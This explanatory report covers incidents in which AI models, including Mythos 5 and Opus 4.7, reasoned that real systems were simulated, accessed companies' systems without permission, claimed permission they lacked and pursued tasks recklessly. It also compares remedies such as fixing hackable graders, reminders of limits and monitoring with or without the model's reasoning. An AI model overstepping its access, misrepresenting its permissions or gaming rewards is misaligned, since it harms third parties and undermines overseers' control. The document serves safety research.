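| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | It claimed permission in 75% of answers, but always conceded that it had none when asked who had granted it |
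| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The systems were part of the exercise | It considered that they might be unrelated in 1% of its reasoning steps |

Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued the task recklessly and shown *biased reasoning*, meaning they interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It judged both to be more severe cases of known faults and found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide anything.

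The company was most concerned about Mythos 5. Researchers replayed its run from just before a harmful decision and added evidence that the system was real. The model then acknowledged that the system might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. It dropped its original plan only when told unambiguously that the system was real, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

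For Opus 4.7, by contrast, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate of further contact with the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. This model's behaviour depended on whether it had permission, so making a test more realistic would not have corrected it.

The internal research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but when researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Google had three similar incidents and, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, did not consider them misalignment because its model stopped each time. Three stops out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, by the formula for small trials in the section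 on evaluation, so replays would be stronger evidence.

Anthropic found no single cause. One possible cause is that many training environments really are simulations, so "this is simulated" was usually a correct conclusion during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest actions. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, which suggests that the reward did not directly encourage it.

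Testing newer models for the fault is hard for the same reason. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### Comparing the remedies

These experiments measured different outcomes, so the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable.

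| Remedy | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better graders | A model trained on hackable environments and eight ordinary models | Carried out a simulated attack on another company in 38% and 0% of runs |
| More varied environments | Mythos 5 and a version trained with more tasks that teach limits | Average biased-reasoning score of 4.1 and 2.8 (1 is best, 10 worst) |
| Reminder of the task's limits | No reminder, one just before the decision, and one three turns earlier | Mythos 5 stopped in 0%, 90% and 40% of replays |
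| Permission to give up | The internal model, told it could end an impossible task without penalty | Gave up within four turns in every replay from the point where its target failed |
| Monitoring | The same monitor with and without access to Mythos 5's reasoning | Flagged about 1% and 50% of actions |

Better graders remove the incentive to cheat, but nobody has measured how repairing graders affects an ordinary model. The figures in the table show only how much damage many bad graders can do. Repairing them also takes a lot of work. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as hackable rewards and broken tasks. Its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

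The added environments include tasks made impossible, where the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Ordinary training may never teach a model to accept failure, because a grader that rewards only success gives no credit for stopping. The test covered 12 scenarios that Anthropic built to provoke biased reasoning, so the improvement in everyday use may be smaller.

Changing the instructions is quick but less dependable. The reminder lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's own activity, so a limit stated once at the start of a long task may not hold. Anthropic now asks its testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment that may be false. Giving the model permission to stop looks especially useful, since two of the four incidents followed the loss of the original target. The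 early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for abandoning it didn't work.

Instructions can also limit what a model learns from a faulty grader. In *inoculation prompting*, the training instructions say that cheating is acceptable or ask for it. This almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour in the November 2025 study. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic already uses the method to train Claude. In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a model on examples of cheating with instructions that requested it, and the model did not learn to cheat. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to follow an unusual request rather than to break rules. But the grader is still faulty, so attempts that exploit it teach the model little about the real task.

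Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor helped in one case and hurt in the other. Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated, so hiding it improved detection. Hiding the internal research model's reasoning made detection worse, because the monitor detected the harm only when the model wrote about it. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would cover both cases but would produce more false alarms.

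Reviewing a model on real work can still lead a developer to choose the wrong version. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of the environments that teach limits and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks it was a mistake to leave those environments out.
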